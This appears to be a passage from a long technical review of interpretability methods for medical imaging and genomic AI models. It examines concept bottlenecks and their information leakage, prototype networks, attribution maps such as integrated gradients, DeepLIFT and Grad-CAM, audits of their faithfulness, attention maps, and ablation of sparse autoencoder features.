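| Narrowed joint space | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
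| Bone spurs | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Calcification | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Severity | | | 1.8 | | 0.6 |

The nearest whole grade drops from 2 to 1, and the table shows exactly why.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' recorded ones. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error (the root mean square error) from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No doctors took part, so the experiment does not show how often a doctor would notice a wrong score or change a right one. Their second network had three layers, which also made it harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Corrections helped a linear version less, and the researchers could not explain why.

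The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. Without any corrections, the best versions had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, and one version needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the harder task of distinguishing 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was less accurate than the ordinary network, with an error rate of 19.9% compared with 17.5%.

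A mistake in one important finding can make the final result wrong. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that also grades knees from named findings. When its developers withheld the evidence on joint space, its accuracy on the most severe knees fell from 88% to 0%. This dependence makes medical sense, because loss of joint space largely defines the higher grades. But the system's grading of bone spurs agreed only weakly with the human labels (average kappa 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so a doctor would need to check its findings.

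### Prototype networks: this region resembles that case

Radiologists often explain a judgement by pointing to a similar case. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a network that classifies breast masses in this way. The network first predicts whether the edge of a mass is sharp, blurred or spiky, then uses that to predict whether the mass is cancerous.

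The network divides the image around the mass into 196 patches and computes an embedding for each. It compares every patch with 11 prototypes, each of which is the embedding of a patch from a real training mammogram, so a doctor can look at it. If d is the squared distance between the two embeddings, their similarity is

s = log((d + 1)/(d + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, an identical patch scores 9.2, a patch at d = 1 scores 0.69, and one at d = 9 scores 0.11. The network averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype. One weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of edge, and another weighted sum turns the edge scores into a cancer score.

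An early version of the network had high accuracy but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the edge of the mass. Interpretable design does not prevent such shortcuts, but here it helped the researchers see one. They had a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images, and penalised the network during training for responding elsewhere.

The final model correctly identified the type of edge in 83% of 78 test images (95% confidence interval 75% to 92%). Barnett and colleagues observed no loss of performance compared with an ordinary network trained on the same data, but a test this small could miss a difference of several points. They also excluded 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly because surrounding tissue obscured the edge. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) extends the design to prototypes of several sizes.

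The method shows a doctor which past case mattered, but not how the two images are alike. An ordinary deep network computes the embeddings, so a doctor might think two patches match because both are spiky when the model places them close together because both are bright.

### Genomic models with physical parameters

A DNA letter has no visible finding for a doctor to check, so genomics researchers instead fit equations whose parameters have a physical meaning. The data come from multiplex assays, which can measure the effects of thousands to millions of variants at once. *MAVE-NN* (Tareen, Kooshkbaghi and colleagues, 2022) provides software for fitting biophysical and other models to these measurements.

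A simple biophysical model describes how a protein binds to DNA. Each letter of the binding site adds to or subtracts from the binding energy E, and the chance that the protein occupies the site is

1/(1 + e^E),

with E in units of thermal energy. Lower energy means tighter binding. Suppose a mutation raises E by 3. At a strong site with E = −6, occupancy falls only from 99.8% to 95%. At a weaker site with E = −2, the same mutation reduces it from 88% to 27%. One number per letter can therefore explain why a mutation matters in one place and hardly at all in another.

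Researchers sometimes get the idea for an equation from patterns in the data. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* mapped all 262,144 possible nine-letter versions of the Shine-Dalgarno sequence, which helps bacteria start making a protein. The best versions shared a core pattern at different distances from the start of the gene, which led the researchers to a readable thermodynamic model. Such models are convincing for one short element, but none covers the range of AlphaGenome.

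SQUID approximates a large model of that kind with a simple equation around a single DNA sequence. It makes many mutated copies of the sequence, runs the large model on each, and fits the equation to the predictions. Suppose the large model predicts a gene activity of 10 for a sequence with two binding sites, 4 without site A, 5 without site B, and 3 without either. Subtracting the separate losses of 6 and 5 from 10 would give −1 instead of 3, so the equation needs an extra term of +4 for the interaction between the sites. According to *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, SQUID can fit interactions like this as well as biophysical equations, but it takes too much computing to use beyond selected places in the genome.

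SQUID's equation is readable, but it is an added explanation in Rudin's sense, because the large model still makes the prediction. The same review describes a way to make the large model itself a little more readable, by building strong constraints into its design so that its first layer can learn whole binding patterns. The first layer of an ordinary genomic network does not learn them reliably.

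### Accuracy on foundation-model embeddings

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her main evidence concerns data whose inputs are already meaningful, such as age or number of past arrests. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but being able to understand the results and correct the data led to significant improvements.

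Rudin also offers a reason to expect good interpretable models elsewhere. Many different models may be almost equally accurate on a finite dataset. She calls this group of models the "Rashomon set", and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This makes it plausible that such a model exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, and she presents the idea as a theory still to be confirmed.

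The most recent comparison for medical images is in *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026). Its model learns 144 concepts from a frozen DINOv3 encoder, without concept labels, and groups them into four to six scales. Each concept adds evidence for one or more diagnoses. The model's score for a diagnosis is exactly the sum of the evidence from the scales and a fixed offset for that diagnosis. The table gives results for four public datasets. The first three columns show balanced accuracy in per cent, which counts every class equally, and the last shows AUROC × 100.

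| Model | Skin lesions | Blood cells | Bone marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 71.1 | 96.6 | 59.4 | 75.2 |
| Attentive probe, which weights image patches | 76.4 | 98.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| PIP-Net, prototypes | 69.6 | 97.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| LF-CBM, concepts named in advance | 65.5 | 93.6 | 50.6 | 79.7 |
| DDxBasis, learned concepts | 86.1 | 99.4 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
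| Best published specialised models | 85.3–87.5 | 98.9–99.0 | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

DDxBasis supports Rudin's claim, but PIP-Net and LF-CBM show that it does not hold for every interpretable design. LF-CBM's results are not strictly comparable because it used a different encoder, MedSigLIP, which could recognise only 4 of 30 terms for the appearance of bone marrow cells. Part of DDxBasis's lead comes from using all 12 layers of the encoder. When linear probes on all 12 layers vote, their accuracy on skin rises from 71.1% to 76.8%, which is still more than nine points below DDxBasis. DDxBasis's developers ran these comparisons themselves, except for the published results in the last row.

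### Hidden information in the concept scores

A concept bottleneck's accuracy can depend on information that its findings do not show. Suppose two knees both have bone spurs, and the first network scores the severe case 0.95 and the mild one 0.80. A doctor reads both scores as "spurs present", but the second network can use the difference to tell the knees apart. If the doctor confirms the finding by setting both scores to 1, that difference is lost and the grade may change, even though the doctor agreed with the model.

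Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the diagnosis as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Y is the diagnosis, C the true finding and Ĉ the model's score for it. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A score can also leak information about other findings. Either kind undermines the main reason for building the model, because the visible findings are no longer the whole of its reasoning.

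Accuracy does not reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a direct test that uses the findings least related to the diagnosis. If the model's scores for these findings predict the diagnosis better than the true findings do, the scores are leaking. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures how much accuracy on bird photographs drops when the scores are rounded to discrete values.

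A low leakage score is not enough either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a design called ECBM scored close to zero, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so encoding extra information in the concepts would do little to improve its predictions.

The usual remedy is to train the two networks separately, with the second learning only from the radiologists' true findings, so it cannot learn what small differences in the first network's scores mean. Koh and colleagues found that this raised the error on the knee data only from 0.418 to 0.435, and gave the best results once every finding had been corrected. When they instead trained both networks together and gave the findings very little weight, replacing the scores with the true values made the predictions slightly worse.

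### Concepts that nobody has named

Separate training works well for knee arthritis because doctors define the grades by the findings. It is less suitable for tasks like predicting a tumour's mutations from a slide, where nobody has a full list of relevant findings. Before Kim and colleagues reported "hobnailing" as a sign of *EGFR* mutations, developers would have had no reason to include it in a bottleneck for predicting mutations.

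Rudin replies that if a complex model can use a hidden pattern, a skilled enough designer might build an interpretable model that finds it too. This is reasonable for a table of patient data, where an unexpected pattern still involves familiar quantities, but less convincing for raw DNA or pixels, where the designer must first decide which quantities the model can use.

One workaround is to connect the second network directly to the image as well. This recovers information that the findings miss, but a doctor who corrects a finding can no longer be sure that the correction takes full effect, because the direct connection may carry the same finding. The direct connection can also determine much of the decision. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a model of this type called PCBM-h came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays, but its unexplained part supplied 35% to 79% of the margin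 between diagnoses.

DDxBasis learns its concepts from the images instead of using a fixed list, and it can represent distinctions that its training labels leave out. On blood cells, one scale placed five stages of maturation roughly in order (rank correlation 0.87), although the labels had merged them into two groups. In another test, Huang and colleagues labelled rare "hairy cells", a sign of one form of leukaemia, as ordinary lymphocytes. One scale still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.86 when the model had trained with separate labels.

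The drawback is that someone must work out what each scale means, as researchers must with SAE features. The arithmetic in DDxBasis is exact, but a wrong name for a scale would still mislead a doctor. Huang and colleagues used vision-language models to suggest names, which blinded clinicians have not yet checked. Five structures marked by dermatologists allowed a partial check of the skin scales, and four of the five names that could be compared with them matched.

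### Using a large model to find a signal and a simple one to decide

Rudin accepts complex models as a step in discovery, as long as they do not make the final decision. Researchers can use a large model to find a signal, work out what it is, and build a simple model that measures it. They often call this distillation, though the term also covers training a small model to copy a large one's outputs. Goodfire's distilled Alzheimer's classifier follows this approach.

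Her objection to imitations does not apply to the resulting simple model, because that model makes the decision and its calculation is the explanation. Occasional disagreement with the large model doesn't matter. The simple model still needs its own test on patients, since it may have lost something useful from the large model or kept a shortcut.

Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, tried a version of this for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They trained linear models on the embeddings of two foundation models to estimate eight features that radiologists describe, such as a spiky outline. An additive classifier then combined these estimates with the nodule's size.

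| Model, tested on 2,487 nodules from another hospital | AUROC with CT-FM | AUROC with FMCIB |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the embedding | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Eight estimated features and size | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Size alone, without a foundation model | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The distilled models beat the probes, but the probes were not given the nodule's size, and size alone did as well as the distilled models. The feature estimates were also poor. The best accounted for 24% of the variation in radiologists' ratings, and those for calcification, roundness and internal structure accounted for almost none. If a doctor saw that a "spiky outline" had raised a patient's risk, the score behind that explanation would account for at most 17% of the variation in radiologists' ratings of that feature. Tushar and colleagues acknowledge that size supplied most of the accuracy, and plan to compare their models with probes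 that also receive it.

Rudin has proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For lung nodules, a useful report would have to include the simplest such method, which is measuring the nodule.

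## Do attribution maps show what the model relied on?

Few large models are built to be interpretable, so researchers usually try to explain a single prediction by computing an attribution map, which scores each letter or pixel of the input. A biologist can use the map to look for the binding site behind a prediction, and a radiologist can check whether the model responded to the lung or to the edge of the film. Both uses are sound only if the scores are faithful to what the model computed.

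### How the methods compute their scores

In-silico mutagenesis is the most direct method for DNA. It replaces each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives, runs the model on every changed sequence, and records how much the output falls. Suppose a model gives the sequence CGAT a probability of 0.80 of binding a certain protein (all numbers are invented).

| Original letter | Output after each change | Average output | Score (fall from 0.80) |
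|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.79 (A), 0.81 (G), 0.80 (T) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| G | 0.30 (A), 0.20 (C), 0.25 (T) | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.10 (C), 0.30 (G), 0.20 (T) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| T | 0.60 (A), 0.50 (C), 0.55 (G) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The prediction depends mostly on G and A and hardly at all on C. A sequence of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 extra runs, which takes a long time with a large model.

Gradients are much faster to compute. Networks usually take each DNA letter as four numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output S changes for a very slight change in the input number xᵢ. A computer can calculate it for every input number by working backwards through the network once. However, a slight change turns A into something like (0.99, 0.01, 0, 0), which is not a letter. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* attributes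 part of the noise in gradient maps to this.

Both methods can miss evidence that the model has twice over. Take a model with

S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1),

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if two binding sites are present and 0 if they are absent. With both sites present, S is 1. Removing either site leaves S at 1, so mutagenesis gives both a score of zero. The gradients are zero too, because the sum is 2 and a slight change in it has no effect. Yet without the two sites S would be 0.

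Integrated gradients avoids this problem. It starts from a baseline x̄, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and adds up the gradients on the way to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real sequence. In the example, the baseline has neither site. The gradient for each site is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the sum reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each site therefore gets a score of 0.5, the average gradient. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, which is 1 here.

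DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it works backward through the network one step at a time instead of following a path between the two. At each step, it divides the change in output among the inputs that changed. In the example, the sum rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so each unit of change in the sum adds 0.5 to the output. Each site again gets 0.5, but the two methods often give different scores in a real network.

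The zeros and the halves are both correct. A researcher who plans to disable one site needs the zeros, because the model predicts that disabling it will have no effect, while a researcher who wants to find everything the model responds to needs the halves.

Grad-CAM is the most common method for images. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score for a diagnosis with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid to get a weight wₖ. If Aₖ is the grid itself, the map is

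max(0, Σ wₖAₖ),

which software then stretches over the image. With a 7 × 7 grid and an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the map cannot outline a small nodule. Most current encoders are transformers, which also have attention weights. These set how much each patch of the image draws on the others, and researchers often plot them as a map.

### Spacing rules from BPNet

The best evidence for attribution maps in genomics comes from BPNet, a network that predicts, letter by letter, where four proteins bind to DNA in mouse stem cells. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) used DeepLIFT to score each letter in 147,974 stretches of 1,000 letters. A program called TF-MoDISco then collected short, high-scoring pieces, aligned similar ones and averaged them into patterns, or motifs. Averaging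 helps because the noise in single maps tends to cancel out across thousands of maps, while a real motif recurs.

The scores around the motif of one protein, Nanog, rose and fell about every 10.5 letters. One turn of the DNA helix is 10 to 11 letters long, so Nanog seems to bind best when other motifs lie on the same side of the helix. The researchers found the same pattern in the distances between motifs in the genome and in the original binding measurements, so DeepLIFT did not create it.

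They also used BPNet to run simulated experiments. They put a Nanog motif into random sequences and recorded the predicted binding, then added a motif for another protein, Sox2, at various distances. A Sox2 motif within about 35 letters strongly increased the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not increase the predicted binding of Sox2.

The team tested this in living cells by using CRISPR to change two letters in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif. Damaging the Sox2 motif removed Sox2 and almost all the Nanog beside it, and weakened binding at the nearby Nanog motif. Damaging the Nanog motif left Sox2 in place but reduced Nanog binding around it. BPNet had predicted all of these changes.

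The maps therefore led to a correct prediction about cells, which is much stronger evidence than a match with a known motif. But the test covered only one region, chosen because it had both motifs and periodic Nanog binding. The edits also damaged the motifs without changing the distance between them. They confirm that Sox2 helps Nanog and not the reverse, but do not directly test the 10.5-letter spacing.

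*JASPAR 2026*, a release of a reference database of binding motifs, used the same tools (BPNet models, DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco) to derive motifs for 240 human proteins. Its curators kept only motifs supported by laboratory evidence from outside living cells. The collection is good evidence that the method can find real motifs, but it doesn't show how often the method fails, because it leaves out the motifs that didn't pass this check.

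### An audit of five methods

Most studies that use attribution maps test them far less than this. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), a University of Exeter paper presented at ICML, surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that applied interpretability methods to biological data. Of these, 86% used a single method, nearly half checked the results by eye, and only 2.81% ran laboratory tests. Most reported one to three successful examples without saying how many others the researchers had looked at.

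To see whether this matters, Zhou and colleagues trained three DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) to predict whether a protein binds a sequence. They then applied five methods to each model: mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. LIME, like SQUID, fits a simple equation to the model's behaviour around one input. The Categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter affects the model's predictions of the other letters.

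The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between two methods never exceeded 0.373, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. For integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian, it was −0.021.

The researchers also compared the maps with binding sites from UniBind, a database based on experiments. For each known site, they found the stretch of the same length with the highest total score and measured how much the two overlapped. The table shows the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3.

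| Protein | Reason for choosing it | Overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | Median above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long, clear motif | Median 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif of about six letters | Median 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the Categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | Binds DNA rich in G and C | Near 0 for most sequences |
| TBP | Binds DNA rich in A and T | Near 0 for most sequences |

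For most of these proteins, a researcher could still find a few sequences on which the map fits the known site perfectly. If a paper showed only those, readers could not tell how well the maps fit on the other sequences.

### How far the audit's conclusions hold

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the 3,575 papers. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with Gemini on the number of methods in every one, so the 86% is probably accurate. The 2.81% figure for laboratory tests is less certain. Gemini and the researcher disagreed on the type of validation in 4% of the papers checked, which is more than 2.81%, and a sample of 100 would contain only about three papers with laboratory tests. The search terms also included proteins and gene expression, so the survey covers machine learning in molecular biology, not just DNA models.

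The disagreement between methods is smaller than it first appears. Most letters in a sequence have little effect on the prediction, so their ranking is close to arbitrary, which lowers the rank correlation even when two methods pick out the same important letters. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the top 20 letters, dividing the number that both methods chose by the number that at least one chose. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. This corresponds to agreement on about 13 letters in 20, since two methods that share 13 choose 27 different letters between them, and 13/27 is 0.48. Zhou and colleagues instead read the average as agreement on fewer than half of the important letters. Other pairs agreed less, and some of that is to be expected, since the Categorical Jacobian does not measure effects on the binding prediction.

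Masking tests can also be hard to interpret. To test faithfulness, Zhou and colleagues replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, starting with those that a method had scored highest. If the method is right, the predicted probability of binding should fall quickly. For SP1 and TBP, it stayed high until almost every letter was masked, whichever method they used. All five methods may have ranked the letters badly, or the model may respond oddly to sequences made mostly of Ns, which are unlike anything in a genome. A comparison with letters masked in random order would help distinguish these explanations. The audit's own guidelines call for one, but its published results do not include it.

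A study of breast MRI scans at the Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Medicine shows how much the replacement can matter. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from the scans in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve of a model with a DINOv3 encoder. A lower area means the model's confidence fell faster, so the map is more faithful.

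| What replaced the removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| The darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Nothing: the transformer skips the patch | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looks no better than a random order when patches are blacked out. With the same scans and maps, it is clearly better than random when the transformer skips the patches instead, which avoids unnatural values altogether. Letting the network skip masked letters would also be a fairer test for DNA transformers, but HyenaDNA is not a transformer and would need a different solution.

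The near-zero overlap for SP1 and TBP is the audit's most striking result, but it may reflect a problem with the models rather than the maps. The researchers matched the non-binding sequences to the binding ones by chromosome and length, but don't mention matching them by the share of G and C. SP1 binds in regions rich in these letters. If binding sequences were 65% G and C and the others 40%, a model could do well by counting letters. A faithful map of that model would spread its scores over every G and C, and the highest-scoring stretch could fall anywhere. Zhou and colleagues suggest that base composition explains the result, but they count it as a failure of the explanations. If the model does rely on composition, the map is faithful and has revealed a shortcut.

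Researchers could test whether a model relies on the binding site by shuffling the letters of each sequence, which destroys the site but keeps the composition. If the model still predicted binding, it would not need the site. They could also retrain the model on better-matched data. *Tangermeme*, which describes a software toolkit for interpreting DNA models, trained its BPNet models with non-binding sequences that had the same share of G and C as the binding ones.

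Another problem is that TBP binds the TATA box and similar motifs, which *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* describes as highly degenerate, meaning that many different sequences can serve as binding sites. In the audit, only 2,313 of roughly 44,000 TBP sequences and 1,808 of nearly 16,000 SP1 sequences had an annotated site. Training mostly on sequences without a clear site does little to teach a model the site. If the shares are the same in the test data, the overlap results are based on about 77 sequences for TBP and 56 for SP1.

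Results from other models also suggest that the methods can find such sites. *ChromBPNet* reports recovering the SP1 motif from attribution scores pooled over all the accessible DNA in five human cell lines. In *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution*, DeepLIFT found clear motifs in a new model where it found only partial motifs, or none, in an older one. The comparison favours the new model because the researchers chose sequences on which it predicted better, but the attribution method was the same and only the model changed.

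None of this justifies the common practice of printing a few good maps. When the map for a single sequence looks strange, a biologist usually cannot tell whether the attribution method or the model is poor, and either way it is not safe to treat the highlighted letters as a binding site.

### What Zhou and colleagues recommend

The audit ends with seven guidelines in three tiers, according to how much work they take.

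| Effort | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Low (the minimum for any study) | Use at least three methods of different types and report how well they agree |
| | Compare the scores with random scores and with maps of shuffled sequences |
| | Choose a numerical measure of success before looking at the maps |
| | Report results for all test cases, and say how any printed examples were chosen |
| Moderate (more computing) | Mask the most important letters, then mask everything else, and compare both with random masking |
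| | Repeat the tests for confident and uncertain predictions, and for different kinds of DNA |
| High (laboratory work) | Select targets at random across the whole range of scores, register them in advance and report every result |

The low tier would take most research groups a few days and would expose many weak results. Even the BPNet study would not meet the high tier, because its researchers picked a promising region to edit.

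Zhou and colleagues also advise researchers to stop if their methods disagree strongly, which is too strict as a general rule. When a sequence has two interchangeable binding sites, mutagenesis and integrated gradients should disagree, and the disagreement is a sign that the model can use either site. Agreement also doesn't prove that a map is right, because several gradient-based methods can share the same fault.

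### Randomised networks and early tests in radiology

Researchers first tested saliency maps systematically on everyday photographs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This erases what the network has learned, so a map of that learning should change completely. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

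Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values while computing the gradient, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many of the network's trained weights the researchers replaced with random ones. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. A viewer who sees a neatly outlined bird in such a map may therefore take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

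Randomizing the network's weights changed the signs of the integrated gradients scores, but the outline of the bird in the input image was still visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the input, which copies some of the image into the map. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map from an untrained network for a real explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task and the images as well as the attribution method. When the researchers used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. If a network is trained on images with one central object, its map may show that object whatever the network's weights are.

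Radiologists need to know whether a saliency map locates the abnormality, as well as whether it depends on the model's weights. Arun and colleagues (2021) examined how well saliency maps locate abnormalities in medical images, and Saporta and colleagues (2022) created a benchmark for chest X-rays. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, summarise research from those years as showing that the maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did, and that several methods failed tests of localisation, robustness or repeatability.

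### Whether a map can warn of a wrong diagnosis

Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether a map can show that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital and tested both models there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

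Both networks passed the randomisation test. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area radiologists had marked 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point on the same findings placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time.

The researchers tested whether a map's concentration on the chest could distinguish correct findings from false alarms. They measured concentration by dividing the share of the map's total score inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest takes up. If the chest fills half the image and has 75% of the score, the result is 1.5. They then calculated an AUROC for this measure and another for the model's own confidence (how far the model's score lay from the cut-off). These are the results for the convolutional network.

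| Test site | AUROC using the map | AUROC using the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The attribution map was no better than chance at identifying the model's errors at the two US hospitals. It was of some use in Hanoi, but the model's confidence was more useful there too. Adding the map to a warning system that already used confidence never raised the AUROC by more than about 0.01. It made the system worse in Hanoi because the relationship between the map and the model's errors had reversed. Predictions whose maps focused on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital and more often right in Hanoi.

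This is a large and careful test, but it reduces each map to one number. A model can focus on the chest but respond to the wrong part of it, which a radiologist might notice. The study rules out a simple automatic alarm based on the chest as a whole. It doesn't test how well radiologists do with the maps, and the experiment with biased models gives little reason to expect that they would do well.

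### Attention maps in vision-language models

Developers of vision-language models often show attention weights as an explanation of an answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested attention maps from MedGemma 4B, versions of it that they had fine-tuned, and two models built by others. They divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered them with grey one at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. These changes give a second map, showing which patches affect the answer.

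If attention were faithful, the attention map would match the map of which patches matter. For the basic MedGemma, the correlation between the two was −0.098 on one collection of X-rays and 0.061 on another, so attention gives almost no indication of which patches matter. On the first collection, attention also failed to focus on the right anatomy. The model's strongest attention covered a smaller share of the area marked by radiologists than of a randomly placed box.

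The radiology model LLaVA-RAD did no better, despite a positive correlation of 0.137. It gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so covering a patch of the image had almost no effect on its answers, which left little for its attention to match. A heatmap over the heart would mislead a doctor into thinking the model had used the heart.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that these heatmaps are at fault, not their tests, because two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed. However, Grad-CAM on one of the classifiers put 20.9% of its score inside the marked area, about the same as the 21.4% for attention in the best MedGemma version. They also report no correlation between Grad-CAM and the covered-patch map for the classifiers, so it is unclear how high a good method would score. The study gives convincing evidence against attention maps in MedGemma but only thin evidence that older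 classifiers have much better maps.

Other methods may do better on transformers. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and a method that combines attention with gradients were consistently the most faithful. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) had found a similar result on two-dimensional images. But Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM agreed poorly with two other methods on their transformer, so a hospital cannot assume that a method that worked on one network will work on another.

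### Attention over patches of a slide

Attention has a more direct role in pathology. Many slide classifiers compute a weight aᵢ for the embedding hᵢ of each patch and base the diagnosis on the weighted sum

Σ aᵢhᵢ.

The weights are part of the final calculation, not an estimate of it, so a patch with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the sum.

*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) tested these weights on 1,674 slides of stomach cancer. Removing the highest-weighted patches lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.104 on average, while removing the same number of random patches lowered it by 0.0006. Keeping only the highest-weighted patches gave about the same prediction as the whole slide. The map is a fairly faithful guide to which patches mattered, but it does not show what the encoder responded to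 within a patch, which could be cell shape or stain colour.

A faithful map can also highlight tissue of no biological interest. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) compared the attention maps of five pathology foundation models with measurements of gene activity across brain tumour tissue. Models with smooth, coherent maps did not necessarily give high weights to biologically meaningful regions. A pathologist who chose a model by how its maps looked could easily pick the wrong one.

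## Do features found inside a model play a part in its predictions?

Attribution maps, which describe the input, share a problem of faithfulness with SAE features and probes, which describe the embeddings inside the network. A probe may show that Evo 2's embeddings contain the position of every exon, but the rest of the network may not use that information to predict the next letter.

A model can contain information that its predictions don't depend on. For example, a hypothetical network might represent each letter of DNA by two numbers. The first is the evidence that the next letter is G. The second is the share of G and C in the sequence so far, which an earlier layer used but all later layers ignore. A probe on the second number could tell many species of bacteria apart, because this share differs between species, but setting the number to zero would not change any predictions.

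A probe can also do part of the computation itself. Embeddings retain much of the original sequence, so a powerful enough probe could learn to find genes from its letters, as ordinary gene-finding software does. Researchers usually keep probes simple for this reason.

Much of the evidence for named features shows that their activity is associated with known labels or properties, without testing whether the model's output depends on them. For example, the F1 scores of Evo 2's exon and intron features measure how well their activity matches known labels. The software library *Genome-Factory* fits regressions between features' activity and properties such as sequence length or the presence of a motif.

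### Testing use by ablation

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers switch the feature off, run the rest of the network and see what changes in the output. Kim and colleagues did this with tissue folds in pathology. How the feature is switched off affects the result, because an SAE never rebuilds an embedding exactly. Replacing the embedding with the SAE's version minus one feature also removes everything the SAE failed to capture.

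Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies of SAEs in language models, give a formula that avoids this:

x′ = x + W_d(f′ − f).

Here x is the original embedding, f its feature activities, f′ the activities after the edit, and W_d the table of feature directions. The formula changes only the edited feature's contribution and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

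The first letter in the earlier SAE example had the embedding (3.0, 2.0), which the SAE rebuilt as (2.9, 2.1). Suppose the model's output is ten times the second number. Feature 1 affects only the first number, so switching it off should not change the output.

| | Embedding | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3.0, 2.0) | 20 |
| Feature 1 off, reconstruction error kept | (0.1, 2.0) | 20 |
| Feature 1 off, reconstruction error lost | (0, 2.1) | 21 |

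The last row would wrongly suggest that the model uses feature 1.

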